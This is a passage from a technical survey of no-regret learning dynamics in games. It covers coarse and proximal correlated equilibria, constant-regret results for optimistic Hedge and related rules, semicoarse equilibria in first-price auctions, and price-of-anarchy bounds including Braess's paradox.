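The record of play shows which strategies were played together. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) explain in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that even if players randomise independently in each round, their joint play averaged over rounds can be correlated. The record can therefore approach a coarse correlated equilibrium while the strategies keep changing.

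### A coin toss with zero regret

In the two-learner example with a = b = ½, suppose a fair coin decides whether the learners play (1, 1/3) or (1/3, 1). Learner 1's loss is 1/6 at the first point and 7/18 at the second, which averages to 5/18. If it committed to a fixed y instead, its expected loss would be ½(y − 1)² + y/3, because x₂ averages 2/3. This is smallest at y = 2/3, where it is also 5/18. By symmetry, neither learner has any regret, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

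Neither point is a Nash equilibrium. At (1, 1/3), learner 1's best response is 5/6 and learner 2's is 1/2. A learner that saw the outcome of the toss could lower its loss by 1/72 each time, but regret compares its play only with fixed strategies. Stronger notions of regret, which also test changes that depend on the learner's own move, would rule out this coin toss.

For any distribution of play with means m₁ and m₂, learner 1's average regret is

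½Var(x₁) + a·Cov(x₁, x₂) + ½(m₁ − (1 − a·m₂))²

Varying x₁ raises the learner's average loss because the loss is curved, but if a is positive, pairing high x₁ with low x₂ lowers it. In the coin toss, the variance is 1/9 and the covariance is −1/9, so the two effects cancel. The last term is zero because each mean is a best response to the other.

The same cancellation occurs if the learners toss a coin to choose between (2, −2/3) and (−2/3, 2). They again have zero regret and an average loss of 5/18, although each could now lower its loss by 2/9 in every round. Zero regret therefore guarantees little about how close the learners are to equilibrium in any particular round.

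### When average strategies reach a Nash equilibrium

In both coin tosses, the average of the two points is (2/3, 2/3), the Nash equilibrium. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009), in *On the Convergence of Regret Minimization Dynamics in Concave Games*, identify a class of games in which this always happens. They call a game socially concave if it meets two conditions. In terms of losses, and apart from the weights, these are the conditions that guaranteed monotonicity earlier:

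- For some positive weights r₁, …, rₙ, the sum r₁ℓ₁ + … + rₙℓₙ is convex in the joint strategy.
- Each loss ℓᵢ is concave in the other agents' strategies together, for every fixed xᵢ.

Let x̄ be the joint strategy in which each agent plays its own average over T rounds. By the concavity condition, the average of ℓᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) over the rounds is at most ℓᵢ(y, x̄₋ᵢ). Agent i's average loss is therefore at most ℓᵢ(y, x̄₋ᵢ) plus its average regret, for every y. By the convexity condition, the weighted sum of the losses at x̄ is at most the weighted sum of the average losses. Now compare agent i with an arbitrary y, and every other agent j with its own average x̄ⱼ. The other agents' losses at x̄ cancel, and

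ℓᵢ(x̄) − ℓᵢ(y, x̄₋ᵢ) ≤ (r₁Reg₁(T) + … + rₙRegₙ(T))/(rᵢT)

The right side tends to zero if every agent's average regret does, so no agent can gain much by leaving x̄.

Two-player zero-sum convex-concave games satisfy both conditions with equal weights. Plain gradient descent can spiral outwards in these games, but if strategies are bounded and steps are suitably small, the average of the strategies it plays still approaches equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind superhuman poker programs, relies on this convergence of averages.

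Cournot competition is socially concave when the price falls linearly with total output and each firm's costs are convex. The Kelly auction is also socially concave, with the same weights as before.

In the two-learner example, each loss is linear in the other learner's variable, so only the convexity condition needs checking. With weights 1 and r, that condition is (a + rb)² ≤ r. A suitable r exists exactly when ab ≤ ¼, which is stricter than Rosen's condition, ab < 1. The game with a = b = ½ has ab = ¼, so it is on the boundary of the class.

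Even in a strongly monotone game, learners with low regret can have average strategies that don't approach equilibrium. When a = b = 0.9, the game is strongly monotone and its only equilibrium is near (0.53, 0.53). If a coin toss each round decides whether the learners play (1.9, −0.1) or (−0.1, 1.9), each has a regret of about −0.15 per round, but their average strategies are (0.9, 0.9). Gradient descent with small steps would converge to the equilibrium in this game because of how it updates the strategies, rather than because it has low regret.

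With a = b = 2 the difference is larger. If the learners alternate between the equilibria (2, −2) and (−2, 2), each has an average loss of −5.5. The best fixed strategy against the same opponent has a loss of 0, so regret is −5.5 per round. Their average strategies are (0, 0), from which each learner would prefer to switch to 1.

### Predictable opponents

The √T lower bound uses random losses that no learner can predict. In a fixed game, an agent's gradient changes only when some agent moves, so if all agents take small steps, each gradient will resemble the last. An optimistic learner therefore uses the last gradient as its prediction of the next.

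Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire (2015) showed that the regret of such a learner satisfies a bound of the form

Reg(T) ≤ A/η + Bη·Σ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − (C/η)·Σ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

for positive constants A, B and C. The middle term is the cost of prediction errors, and the last term is a credit for the learner's own movement. If every agent moves by at most order η in a round, so does each gradient, and the middle term is of order η³T. Choosing η = T^(−1/4) makes both this term and A/η of order T^(1/4). This already improves on √T in every convex game with bounded strategy sets and Lipschitz gradients.

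Adding the bounds for all agents gives a stronger result for their total regret. Each agent's prediction errors come from the agents' movements, but each movement also adds a negative term to the total bound. With a small enough constant step size, these negative terms outweigh the errors, so the sum of the regrets stays below a constant. But as Liu and colleagues explain, one agent's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret in that sum.

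This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where the sum of the regrets is never negative. A constant bound on the sum then limits the agents' total movement, which limits each agent's regret. According to *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026), constant regret per agent was also already known for potential games, harmonic games and variationally stable games. Variationally stable games include the monotone ones.

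### From a power of T to its logarithm

Hedge is the standard learning rule for finite games. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(−η × the action's total past loss). Optimistic Hedge counts the most recent loss twice, using the extra copy as its prediction of the next loss. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) proved that if all n players use Optimistic Hedge, each player's regret over T rounds is at most of order n·log K·log⁴T, where K is the number of actions per player.

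Their proof shows that a player's regret stays low if its losses change little enough from round to round compared with how much they vary across its actions. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with losses that oscillate slightly, turning through an angle ω in each round. The oscillation changes the growth rate of the player's regret in proportion to ½ − cos ω. Oscillations that take more than six rounds to repeat lower the regret because the prediction is mostly right, while faster ones raise it because the prediction is out of phase with the losses.

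Daskalakis and colleagues ruled out harmful oscillations by taking differences of the loss sequence, then differences of those differences, and so on. With a small step size, these repeated differences become tiny, which is impossible if much of the sequence oscillates quickly. In 2026, Ha refined this analysis and obtained a bound of order √n·log K·log T for the same rule.

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) proves a regret bound of order log T for general convex games, using a modified rule. Its main tool, lifting, keeps negative regrets from cancelling positive ones when the agents' regrets are added up. In each round, lifting subtracts the score of the strategy the agent played from every strategy's score, so the played strategy always scores zero. It also adds an artificial option that always scores zero. The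 best alternative in hindsight is then either the best fixed strategy or the artificial option, so the lifted regret is the larger of the ordinary regret and zero. Since lifted regrets are never negative, a bound on their sum also bounds each one.

To include the artificial option, each agent chooses a scale λ between 0 and 1 and a scaled strategy λx, then plays x. When λ is small, a small change in λx can change x a lot. Farina and colleagues therefore add a logarithmic penalty that limits each quantity to changing by a modest factor in one round.

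The final bound is proportional to n, to the dimension of the strategy set and to log T. An agent does not need to know the other agents' losses, or even its own loss function in advance, but it must solve a small optimisation problem over its strategy set in each round. If the other agents stop cooperating, an adapted version of the algorithm still keeps the agent's regret to order √T.

### Constant regret in finite games

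In August 2026, Liu and colleagues removed the dependence on T for finite games. Abbadi and colleagues did so independently in September with a closely related rule. Both rules combine lifting with predictions that use many past rounds.

A learner that predicts gₜ₋₁ makes an error of gₜ − gₜ₋₁, the first difference. If it predicts 2gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂, continuing the latest trend, its error is the second difference, gₜ − 2gₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₂. Abbadi and colleagues use predictions whose errors contain n + 1 differences, which is enough for a game with n players. A change in player 1's payoffs must come from a move by another player, say player 2. That move depends on player 2's own payoffs, and taking another difference links it to the players whose moves changed those payoffs. If the chain returns to a player already in it, the credit for movement offsets the resulting term. Otherwise it adds a new player,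 and because there are only n players, it must return to an earlier one within n + 1 differences.

Repeated differences also amplify rapid oscillations. If a payoff alternates between 1 and −1, each difference doubles its size, so n differences multiply it by 2ⁿ. Liu and colleagues limit this by basing the predictions on exponential moving averages, which give less weight to older payoffs. With ten players, the largest amplification falls from 1,024 to about 1.7. Abbadi and colleagues discount older payoffs in a similar way.

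Lifting also controls how quickly players react. In Liu and colleagues' rule, each player uses Hedge with step size η√λ. A player that has done much better than every fixed action has a small λ, so it responds more slowly to new payoffs.

Also in September 2026, Soleymani and Piliouras found a simpler rule that bases its prediction only on the previous round. For each action, the rule adds up how much better or worse the action has done than the player's actual play, and converts this total into a positive weight. It then multiplies the weight by 1 + 4ηu, where u is the action's advantage in the last round. The proof uses an always-positive function of these totals in place of the regret, so lifting is unnecessary. Soleymani and Piliouras also measure movement with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and suits players who randomise independently. This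 reduces the dependence on the number of players to √n.

| Result | Games | Order of each agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | Convex | T^(1/4) |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021 | Finite | n·log K·log⁴T |
| Farina and colleagues, 2022 | Convex | log T |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | Finite | n²¹·log⁴K |
| Abbadi and colleagues, September 2026 | Finite | n³·log²K |
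| Soleymani and Piliouras, September 2026 | Finite | √n·log K |

With constant regret, the record of play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But the constants can be large. For two players with three actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound of Soleymani and Piliouras is about 421. Ordinary Hedge guarantees regret of at most √(½T·log K) over T rounds with K actions, which is smaller for roughly the first 320,000 rounds. The bound of Abbadi and colleagues is about 13,000, which beats Hedge's only after some 310 million rounds. The bound of Liu and colleagues, which they did not try to optimise, would need more than 10⁸⁰ rounds to beat it. These are worst-case guarantees, so players' actual regret may be much lower.

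*A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) shows that plain Optimistic Hedge can also achieve constant regret. The proof does not show how the constant depends on the size of the game. In November 2026, Dagan and colleagues found that this dependence varies with the number of players. With two players, a suitable step size keeps regret to order K·log K. With three, for every step size below some fixed limit, there is a game in which one player's regret grows exponentially with K. Unless the step size is exponentially small, that player's regret can grow in proportion to T.

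In the three-player game, two players fall into a four-round cycle, which is fast enough to make the third player's predictions harmful. Small steps alone produce only slow cycles, so the construction uses a chain of groups of eight actions, in which each group oscillates twice as fast as the one before. The game shows that the more elaborate rules avoid a real weakness of Optimistic Hedge.

### What the agents must observe

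All these fast rates assume full feedback. In a finite game, each player learns the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' current mixed strategies. In a general convex game, each player learns the exact gradient of its loss at the current joint strategy.

If players see only the results of randomly drawn moves, their observations fluctuate even when nobody changes strategy. Suppose a player's two actions each give a random loss of 0 or 1, with averages that differ by ε. The player needs about 1/ε² rounds to tell which action is better, and until then its average loss per round exceeds the better action's by order ε. After T ≈ 1/ε² rounds, its regret is therefore of order √T. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no single constant bounds regret in every game of a given size. Abbadi and colleagues also note that, without full feedback, standard lower bounds exclude constant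 regret except in very special cases. Soleymani and Piliouras nevertheless list weaker feedback as an open question.

### The gap for general convex games

As of early December 2026, the best known bound per agent for general convex games is still log T. The constant bounds extend to some games with much larger strategy sets. Liu and colleagues note that their method also works for extensive-form games, where players move in turn and may have hidden information, as in poker. But Abbadi and colleagues leave broader classes of games to future work. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026), which studies a stronger form of regret, likewise cites constant bounds on ordinary regret only for finite games.

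The proof by Abbadi and colleagues relies on the fact that expected payoffs in a finite game are linear in each player's probabilities. Any change in a player's payoffs is therefore a sum of terms that are each linear in one opponent's change of strategy. General convex games can lack this property, because an agent's gradient can depend nonlinearly on every agent's strategy, including its own.

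## Equilibrium notions between coarse correlated and correlated

Neither learner has regret under the coin toss between (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1) because ordinary regret compares their play only with fixed strategies. Stronger notions of regret also compare it with rules that adjust whatever a learner played, and plain gradient descent satisfies some of these notions.

### Rules that replace what an agent played

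Let φ be a rule that maps each strategy in an agent's set X to a strategy in X. With fₜ as the agent's loss function in round t, its regret against φ after T rounds is

Reg_φ(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(φ(xₜ))

For a chosen set of rules, the agent's φ-regret is its regret against the best rule in the set. A distribution over joint strategies is an equilibrium for that set if no agent i can gain by applying any of the rules:

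E[ℓᵢ(x)] ≤ E[ℓᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ)]

As before, the record of play is an approximate equilibrium of this kind, and its error is the largest average φ-regret of any agent.

Constant rules give ordinary regret and coarse correlated equilibrium. The set of all rules gives swap regret and correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent has no reason to change even after using its own part of the draw to infer what the others are doing. The coin toss is not a correlated equilibrium, because each learner can tell from its own part which of the two points was drawn.

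### The cost of considering every rule

In a finite game with K moves per player, checking for correlated equilibrium requires only the K(K − 1) rules for each player that replace one particular move with another, and simple learning procedures converge to correlated equilibrium. In a general convex game, a strategy set has infinitely many points, and a rule can change each one differently. Approximating the set with a grid of spacing ε in d dimensions still leaves about (1/ε)ᵈ points.

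*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reviews what is known about minimizing swap regret. The time that the best general algorithms need grows exponentially as the permitted average regret shrinks. Any algorithm for swap regret must take time exponential in either the dimension or the accuracy, even in games where players move in turn, such as poker.

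For smaller sets of rules, most known algorithms follow a scheme that Gordon, Greenwald and Marks published in 2008. In each round, the learner uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm to choose a rule φₜ, then plays a fixed point of that rule, meaning a strategy xₜ with xₜ = φₜ(xₜ). Since fₜ(xₜ) = fₜ(φₜ(xₜ)), the learner's φ-regret equals the ordinary regret of the algorithm that chose the rules. However, both steps can require a lot of computation.

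Linear swap regret allows every rule of the form φ(x) = Ax + b that maps X into itself. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for minimizing it in 2025, but the algorithm relies on the ellipsoid method, which is often too slow for large problems. A more efficient algorithm from 2026 still solves a zero-sum game in every round.

### Proximal regret

Cai and colleagues look instead for rules that gradient descent already handles. Given a function f on X, its proximal map is

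prox_f(x) = the y in X that minimises f(y) + ½‖y − x‖²

The map moves x towards points where f is small, with a penalty for distance. The function need not be convex or continuous, and it may be infinite at some points. It must be lower semi-continuous, meaning that its value cannot jump upwards in the limit, so that a minimum exists when X is compact. If there are several minimisers, the map may choose any of them. Simple choices of f give familiar rules:

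| f(y) | Effect of prox_f on x |
|---|---|
| 0 at u, infinite elsewhere | Replaces x with u |
| 0 on a closed set S, infinite elsewhere | Moves x to the nearest point of S |
| ⟨v, y⟩ | Subtracts v from x, then projects back onto X |
| ½c‖y − u‖² with c > 0 | Moves x a fraction c/(1 + c) of the way to u |
| Constant | Leaves x unchanged |

Proximal regret is φ-regret against all proximal maps. It is at least as large as ordinary regret because the proximal maps include every constant map, and it is never negative because they include the identity map. A proximal correlated equilibrium is a distribution under which no agent gains by applying a proximal map.

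### Why gradient descent keeps proximal regret low

The usual proof for gradient descent tracks the distance from xₜ to one fixed strategy. Here the comparison strategy pₜ = prox_f(xₜ) moves every round, so the distances no longer cancel when added up. Cai and colleagues replace the distance with the Moreau envelope, the smallest value reached in the definition of the proximal map:

M(x) = min over y in X of f(y) + ½‖y − x‖²

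After a gradient step, pₜ is still one of the candidates in the minimum that defines M(xₜ₊₁), so M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(pₜ) + ½‖xₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖². Projection does not increase the distance to pₜ, which lies in X. Expanding the square therefore gives

M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(pₜ) + ½‖xₜ − pₜ‖² − η⟨gₜ, xₜ − pₜ⟩ + ½η²‖gₜ‖²

The first two terms on the right are exactly M(xₜ), because pₜ is the minimiser at xₜ. In each round, M therefore falls by at least η⟨gₜ, xₜ − pₜ⟩, apart from an error of order η². By convexity, that inner product is at least what the agent would have gained by playing pₜ. But M always lies between the minimum of f and that minimum plus D²/2, where D is the diameter of X, so it cannot keep falling. If no gradient is longer than G, adding up the rounds gives

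Reg_φ(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ½ηG²T, where φ = prox_f

With η = D/(G√T), the bound is DG√T, the same as for ordinary regret. The bound does not depend on f, so it holds for every proximal map at once. It also holds whatever the other agents do.

Cai and colleagues show that each agent's regret against the proximal maps of convex functions improves to order T^(1/4) when every agent uses the optimistic gradient method in a convex game with Lipschitz gradients. Since this regret is never negative, a somewhat stronger form of their bound would give each agent constant ordinary regret in general convex games, where the best known bound is still log T.

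### The coin toss and strongly monotone games

The proximal map of f(y) = ½(y − 2/3)² is φ(x) = x/2 + 1/3, which moves a learner halfway to its Nash equilibrium strategy, 2/3. It sends 1 to 5/6 and 1/3 to 1/2. These are the learner's best responses in the two cases, so the map lowers each learner's loss by 1/72 in every round. If the learners continued the coin toss for T rounds, their proximal regret would be at least T/72. Gradient descent with step size 1/√T has proximal regret of at most 16√T, so it cannot continue this pattern for more than about 1.33 million rounds.

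The steps have to be small. With a constant step size of 4, learners that start at (1, 1/3) alternate between the two points forever. Their gradients are 1/6 and −1/6, so each step has length 2/3 and takes them to the other point. This is consistent with the regret bound, which grows in proportion to T when the step size is constant.

In strongly monotone games, rules that move agents part of the way to the Nash equilibrium x⋆ exclude every other outcome. Let x be drawn from a proximal correlated equilibrium, and suppose agent i moves a fraction α of the way from xᵢ to xᵢ⋆. This cannot lower its expected loss. Dividing the change by α, letting α shrink to zero and adding over all agents gives

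E⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ ≤ 0

But in a strongly monotone game, ⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ is at least μ‖x − x⋆‖², so the distribution must put all its probability on x⋆.

Ordinary regret allows other outcomes because it compares a learner's play only with always playing one fixed strategy. Suppose the learners in the game with a = b = 0.9 toss a coin to choose between (1.9, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.9). A learner that always played its equilibrium strategy instead would raise its average loss by 0.20, but one that moved a quarter of the way from the chosen strategy to the equilibrium strategy each time would lower it by about 0.056.

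### Exact-form rules and rotation

Gradient descent also has low regret against some rules that are not proximal. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, considers small changes of strategy in the direction of the gradient of a function h. If projection has no effect, the sum of the gains from these changes along the path of gradient descent is approximately proportional to the total change in h. This change is bounded, so the average gain tends to zero.

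Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, apply this idea to complete moves. They call a rule exact-form if its displacement is the gradient of some function Ψ:

x − φ(x) = ∇Ψ(x)

If ∇Ψ is Lipschitz with constant L and Ψ varies by at most B over X, gradient descent with a suitable step size has regret of at most G√(6LBT) against φ. The map φ(x) = −x on [−2, 2] is exact-form, with Ψ(x) = x², but it is not proximal, because the proximal maps on an interval are exactly the non-decreasing functions.

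Soleymani and colleagues also prove a converse. If the displacement is not a gradient, its integral around some closed loop is non-zero. An adversary can choose losses that drive gradient descent around this loop. Each step is −ηgₜ, so the regret from one lap is roughly the size of the integral divided by η. A lap takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/η, so the average regret per round stays fixed however small η is. To be a gradient, a smooth displacement must have matching cross-derivatives, which is also the test for potential games.

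The additional rules do not change the exact equilibria. If a rule lowers an agent's expected loss, moving only part of the way also lowers it, because the loss is convex. A short enough version of any smooth exact-form rule is proximal. On an interval, every continuous displacement is the derivative of some function. Soleymani and colleagues use this to prove that proximal and full correlated equilibria coincide when every agent's strategy set is a bounded interval, as in the two-learner example.

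In two dimensions, a rule can also rotate an agent's strategy, and the two notions can differ. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose points x and s in the unit disk. Player 1's loss is ⟨Js, x⟩, where J rotates a vector 90° anticlockwise, and player 2's loss is always zero. If both play the same point, drawn uniformly from the disk, player 1's loss is zero because Jx is perpendicular to x.

An exact-form rule would lower player 1's expected loss by the average of ⟨Jx, ∇Ψ(x)⟩. This is the rate at which Ψ changes as x moves around a circle centred on the origin, so it averages to zero on every such circle. The distribution is therefore a proximal correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1 could rotate its point clockwise by 90° and move it to the edge of the disk, which would give a loss of −‖x‖, or −2/3 on average.

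Learning can produce a similar pattern. If player 1 uses gradient descent and player 2 always plays the same point as player 1, player 1 circles the edge of the disk clockwise and has zero loss in every round. Its loss would be −1 if it rotated each play a further quarter-turn clockwise. This rotation is a linear rule, so an algorithm with low linear swap regret could not keep missing this gain. But linear swap regret does not cover non-linear rules such as moving to the nearest point of a set, so neither notion contains the other.

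The class of rules also depends on the algorithm. Mirror descent can use a distance that suits the strategy set better than Euclidean distance, and Cai and colleagues extend their proof to it using a matching proximal map. Soleymani and colleagues show that mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader can behave differently at the boundary, even with the same regulariser. For one rule on a square, mirror descent has regret of order √T, while an adversary can force follow-the-regularized-leader to have regret proportional to T.

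### Outcomes in first-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, study auctions of one item in which every bidder's value is known. They prove that correlated equilibria are always efficient, meaning that the item goes to a bidder who values it most, and that revenue is at least the second-highest value. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, even if nobody bids above their own value, the winner's expected value can be as low as 81% of the highest value, and revenue can be as low as 26% of the second-highest.

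Bidders without regret can produce an inefficient outcome. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8. A mediator draws u uniformly from [0, 1] and has both bid 8(1 − u²), with ties broken by a coin toss. The average bid is 16/3, so the bidders' expected profits are 7/3 and 4/3. The best fixed bids would earn them only 2 and 32/27, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet the bidder with the lower value wins half the time. Either bidder could nearly double its profit by slightly raising whatever bid it was told to make.

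When there are finitely many possible bids, the auction is a finite game, and gradient descent adjusts the probability of each bid. The rule "raise every bid by one step" then moves probability in one direction only, so it is not exact-form, and the guarantee for gradient descent does not cover it. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out which linear rules it does cover. They are all combinations of two kinds:

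- Choose a set of moves and replace each of them with a uniformly random move from outside the set.
- Arrange some moves in a cycle and replace each with one of its two neighbours, chosen with equal probability.

Cai and colleagues show that these correspond to the linear rules with a symmetric matrix A. The resulting equilibria are called semicoarse. Ahunbay and Bichler illustrate the difference with a game in which player 2 tries to match player 1's choice between two moves, but also has a third move that never earns anything. If player 2 matches in nearly every round, it can sometimes play the useless move and still have no ordinary regret, because any fixed move would match only half the time. Replacing the useless move with a random choice between the other two would gain ½ on average each time, so player 2 never plays the useless move in a semicoarse equilibrium.

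In auctions with evenly spaced bids and at least three bidders who share the highest value, semicoarse equilibria contain only Nash outcomes. At least two of those bidders bid their full value or one step less, and the winner's value is at most one step below the highest. The proof considers replacing any bid that is not among the k bids just below the highest value with a random one of those k. The inefficient coarse equilibria therefore cannot persist if all bidders use gradient descent with suitably decreasing step sizes.

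With only two top-value bidders, the result depends on the spacing of the bids. In a calculation with 51 evenly spaced bids, Ahunbay and Bichler find a semicoarse equilibrium far from the Nash outcome. When they space the low bids more closely, the numerical solution concentrates on the top two bids. A projected gradient step compares each bid's payoff with an average payoff, so adding or duplicating bids changes that average and the path of learning. Duplicating moves has no such effect on ordinary correlated or coarse correlated equilibria.

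Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, extend the semicoarse notion to bidders who know only their own values. With continuous bids and independent values drawn from the same distribution, the auction has a unique correlated equilibrium, but for some distributions the set of coarse equilibria remains large however fine the bid grid is. In many of the cases they compute, the semicoarse set shrinks towards the unique equilibrium as the grid becomes finer. This helps explain why gradient learners often come close to equilibrium in auction experiments, although first-price auctions are not monotone games. There is still no full proof of convergence.

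## How far equilibrium falls short of the social optimum

Learners can quickly reach an equilibrium where they all have higher losses than they would at some other joint strategy. How much higher their losses are depends on how each agent affects the others, and the gradients that the agents follow don't include those effects.

### Effects on other agents

The gradient of the social cost C in agent i's variables has two parts:

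∇ᵢC(x) = ∇ᵢℓᵢ(x) + eᵢ(x), where eᵢ(x) is the sum of ∇ᵢℓⱼ(x) over all j ≠ i

The term eᵢ, which economists call an externality, measures how a small change by agent i affects everyone else. At an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, ∇ᵢℓᵢ is zero and only eᵢ remains. Such an equilibrium can be a social optimum only if the effects of each agent's small changes on the others sum to zero.

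If the social cost is jointly convex, the externalities also limit the shortfall. Convexity gives C(x⋆) − C(y) ≤ ⟨∇C(x⋆), x⋆ − y⟩ for every joint strategy y. At an equilibrium x⋆, the part of the right side that comes from the agents' own gradients is at most zero, so

C(x⋆) − C(y) ≤ ⟨e(x⋆), x⋆ − y⟩

In the two-learner example with a = b = ½, each externality is 1/3 at the equilibrium (2/3, 2/3), and the social optimum (½, ½) is 1/6 away in each variable. The shortfall is therefore at most 1/9. The exact shortfall is 1/18, because the social cost is 5/9 at the equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum. The price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal cost, is 10/9.

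More generally, if a = b = c with c between 0 and ½, the price of anarchy is

(c + 2)(2c + 1)/(2(c + 1)²)

This approaches 1 as the coupling weakens and reaches 10/9 at c = ½.

The price of anarchy is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set on the loss scale. Adding 1 to each learner's loss doesn't change anyone's behaviour, but at a = b = ½ it lowers the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 46/45. The ratio is therefore most informative when zero has a natural meaning, such as no travel time. It isn't useful when the optimal cost is zero or negative.

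### Fast convergence to a costly equilibrium

The game with a = 3 and b = −3 is strongly monotone, so gradient descent with a suitable step size converges quickly. The interaction terms cancel in the sum of the losses, leaving

C = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)²

This is zero at (1, 1) but 0.9 at the equilibrium, (−0.2, 0.4). Monotonicity restricts only the joint gradient F, which omits the externalities, so it cannot guarantee a low social cost.

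Moving from the equilibrium to the social optimum lowers learner 2's loss from 0.42 to −3 but raises learner 1's from 0.48 to 3. Learner 1 would benefit from the move only if learner 2 compensated it.

But a smaller move would lower both learners' losses. Near the equilibrium, raising x₁ lowers learner 2's loss and raising x₂ lowers learner 1's, while a small change barely raises the loss of the learner that makes it. At (−0.1, 0.5), the losses are 0.455 and 0.275, both lower than at equilibrium. Neither learner would make its part of this move alone, because that would slightly raise its own loss.

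### Bounding the loss without finding the equilibria

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a condition that bounds the price of anarchy even when nobody can calculate the equilibria. Let y be a social optimum. For each agent separately, consider its loss if it switched to yᵢ while the others kept playing x. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if these losses satisfy

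ℓ₁(y₁, x₋₁) + … + ℓₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ) ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x)

for every joint strategy x, with λ > 0 and μ < 1. This μ is unrelated to the constant in strong monotonicity. Roughgarden's basic definition requires the inequality for every pair x and y, but a single social optimum y is enough for the results below.

If x is a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to yᵢ. The social cost C(x) is therefore at most the left side of the inequality, which gives

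C(x) ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x), and so C(x) ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(y)

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only to compare each agent's play with one fixed strategy, yᵢ. Low regret guarantees the same comparison on average. If the agents play for T rounds, adding up the inequality over the rounds shows that

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(y) + (Reg₁(T) + … + Regₙ(T))/((1 − μ)T)

The bound therefore also applies to coarse correlated equilibria, and to low-regret learners whose strategies never settle.

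For the two learners with a = b = ½, take y = (½, ½), λ = 5/8 and μ = ½. With s = x₁ + x₂, the left side of the inequality is ¼ + ¼s. The right side exceeds it by ¼(s − 3/2)², which is never negative, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/8)/(1/2) = 5/4. No other choice of λ and μ gives a better bound here, although the true ratio is 10/9. The bound is loose because the inequality must hold at every joint strategy, including those far from equilibrium.

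Some games have no such bound. For example, when a = 3 and b = −3, the optimal cost is zero. Any valid λ and μ would then imply that the equilibrium cost is also zero, but it is 0.9.

The average cost can approach the bound faster than ordinary regret bounds suggest if we accept the slightly weaker factor λ/(1 − μ − ε). Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, show this for finite games. If n players with d actions each use Hedge with learning rate ε, the remaining error is proportional to n·log d/(εT), so it shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T. The players need to see only what each of their actions would have cost against the moves the others actually made, not against the others' probabilities.

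### Routing and Braess's paradox

In a routing game, drivers choose paths through a network and each road becomes slower as more of them use it. Suppose that a road with traffic z has an affine delay, pz + q, where p and q are not negative, and that each driver is too small to affect the delay. Let w be the traffic on the same road at the social optimum. Since zw ≤ w² + ¼z²,

(pz + q)w ≤ (pw + q)w + ¼(pz + q)z

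Adding this up over all the roads gives the smoothness inequality with λ = 1 and μ = ¼, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

If each driver counts as one whole unit of traffic, a driver who joins a road also raises its load, so z + 1 replaces z on the left side. For whole numbers w and z, w(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)w² + (1/3)z². This gives λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 and a bound of 5/2, which some networks reach. Roughgarden proves that in congestion games, which include these routing games, smoothness gives the best possible worst-case bound for any class of delay functions. The worst case for low-regret learners is therefore no worse than the worst case for Nash equilibria.

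Braess's paradox is the best-known example of inefficient routing. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version with 18 drivers and two routes. Each route has one road that costs 10 times the number of drivers on it and another that always costs 210. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, so each driver's cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

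Now suppose a free bridge lets drivers use both of the roads that can become congested and avoid both fixed charges. A congested road never costs more than 180, so each driver prefers the bridge whatever the others do. When all 18 take it, each pays 180 + 180 = 360. A driver who returned to an old route would pay 30 more but save the others 170 in total.

The average cost would fall to about 298 if only two to four drivers took the bridge and the others divided evenly. Adding the bridge raises everyone's cost because too many drivers use it, and a larger model class can harm a learner in a similar way.

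In the version used in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025), the average travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the social optimum. The ratio is exactly 4/3, so the bound for small drivers cannot be lowered.

### Local smoothness

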